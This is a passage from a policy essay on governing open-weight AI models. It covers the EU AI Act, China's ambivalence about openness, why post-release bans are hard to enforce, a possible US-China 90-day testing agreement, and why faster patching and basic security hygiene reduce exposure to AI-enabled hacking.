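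The Act might have led Z.ai to publish a risk assessment for GLM-5.2, which it launched without a safety framework, but it probably would not have stopped the company from releasing the weights. A Chinese company with few assets in Europe can ignore a fine, at least until it wants European customers, and an order to withdraw a model doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Özcan and colleagues explain that the voluntary code for complying with the Act emphasises safeguards before release, since developers can hardly monitor an open model afterwards. They also warn that Europe could scrutinise closed models heavily while similar open ones get little oversight.

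### What does China want?

The Chinese government has more power over these releases than the US government or the EU, because most of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disputes some observers' reading of President Xi's speech of 17 July as a decision to keep publishing whatever the risk. Xi called on countries to "encourage open source and openness", but that phrase dates from a 2017 plan, written before large language models existed, and the second of the speech's four main points was about security and control.

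Webster concludes that China wants both openness and control, and has not decided how to balance them. Events since July support him. The Commerce Ministry held talks that month about limiting foreign access, and export controls were drafted in October, but Moonshot could still publish Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

Webster also reasons that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials must have found the risk acceptable. This is plausible, but perhaps nobody in government had tested the models in time, or ministries disagreed. The benefits to China are clearer, since free models spread Chinese technology and attract investors and talent.

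He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change the policy, but doubts that fear of dissidents will, because the state already watches its domestic internet closely. When he wrote in August, Chinese models had performed well below the best American ones in British and American hacking tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since narrowed that gap, and criminals can use it against hospitals in China as easily as against those in the United States.

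### Could a government enforce a ban?

A government could stop its own companies from publishing a model and order hosts and websites within its borders to take it down. It could also forbid businesses to use the model, and most would obey. But it could not remove the model from private machines. Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce* reports that American officials have acknowledged this.

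The page for GLM-5.3 has shown 410,074 downloads in a month and lists 37 compressed versions made from it. If only one download in a hundred represented a separate owner, there would be about 4,100 copies. If a worldwide ban removed 99 per cent of those, 41 would remain, and any of their owners could upload the model again. Someone could also retrain it slightly and rename it. Anysphere was selling Composer 2 openly, yet it took an outside expert to recognise it as a Moonshot model.

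Banning a model after its release could still reduce casual misuse, because hosts like Hugging Face would delete their copies and fewer people would find it. But the people most likely to keep their copies would be those already willing to break the law. A ban looks more worthwhile for a model that nobody has published yet, because a government then has to persuade or stop only one developer.

### Could the United States and China agree on release?

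In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that the US and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to rein in open-weight models. Washington wanted to protect its AI companies, while Beijing was considering how to keep valuable technology at home. Neither reason leads directly to a shared rule on hacking, and the two governments have no published agreement on releasing weights.

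Such an agreement would be easier to check than most proposals for controlling AI. Each country can see when the other's companies publish a model and can download it for testing, whereas a limit on training might require inspectors in data centres. An anonymous upload would be harder to attribute, although testers could compare it with known models.

An agreement between the US and China to limit open release would hurt Chinese companies more. America's best models are closed, so its leading companies would lose almost nothing and might be rid of their cheapest competitors. Chinese companies would lose their main way of winning foreign users, so Beijing would probably want something in exchange, such as easier access to chips, which many in Washington would refuse. France's Mistral and others could also keep publishing open models unless their governments joined.

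A smaller agreement on notice and testing seems more realistic. Each country's developers could promise to wait 90 days between launching a cyber-capable model and publishing its weights, while testers and selected defenders from both countries used it. Because every leading developer would wait, none would fall behind a rival by doing so. The agreement would have moved the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights from 4 November to 21 January 2027. GLM-5.2 might not have been capable enough for the wait to apply. The two countries would have to trust each other's choice of defenders, since early access is also useful to a spy agency.

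### Defence that works whatever developers release

In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, called for urgent action on AI-driven attacks. Uren takes this to mean the agencies accept that governments can no longer keep strong hacking tools from attackers. If so, the most dependable policy is to make attacks fail more often.

We can compare faster patching with a delayed release using the earlier example of 100,000 vulnerable machines. A "machine-day" is one day that one machine remains unpatched after attackers have an exploit. If owners patch a share *p* of the remaining machines each day and the exploit arrives on day *s*, the total exposure is 100,000 × (1 − *p*)^*s* ÷ *p* machine-days.

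| Share of unpatched machines patched each day | Exploit on day 2 | Exploit on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.8 million machine-days | 7.4 million machine-days |
| 5% | 1.8 million machine-days | 0.4 million machine-days |

With the slow patching rate and the early exploit, a 28-day delay reduces exposure by about a quarter. Patching five times as fast reduces it by about four-fifths, and doing both reduces it by 96 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general, because a delay removes only the first few weeks of exposure, while faster patching also shortens the long period afterwards. Faster patching also works against attackers who have their own exploits or use a closed model.

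Patching can't stop an attack on a flaw that nobody has reported, so organisations also need to limit what an intruder can do after getting in. They can require a second proof of identity at login, delete old accounts, take unnecessary machines off the internet and divide the network so that one stolen password doesn't open everything. Offline backups let a company recover from a ransom attack without paying. Most of the attacks that Britain's NCSC has seen exploited the absence of these old precautions. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed in all 12 of its attempts on AISI's carefully secured cyber range.

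Many organisations know this advice but lack the staff to follow it. A clinic with no security team can't patch within hours, and some medical devices no longer receive updates. Governments can move part of the work to suppliers, who can repair a product once for all their customers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, will require manufacturers of most connected products to provide security updates from December 2027. The clinic has to replace older equipment that nobody will update, or keep it off the internet, and may need public money to do either.
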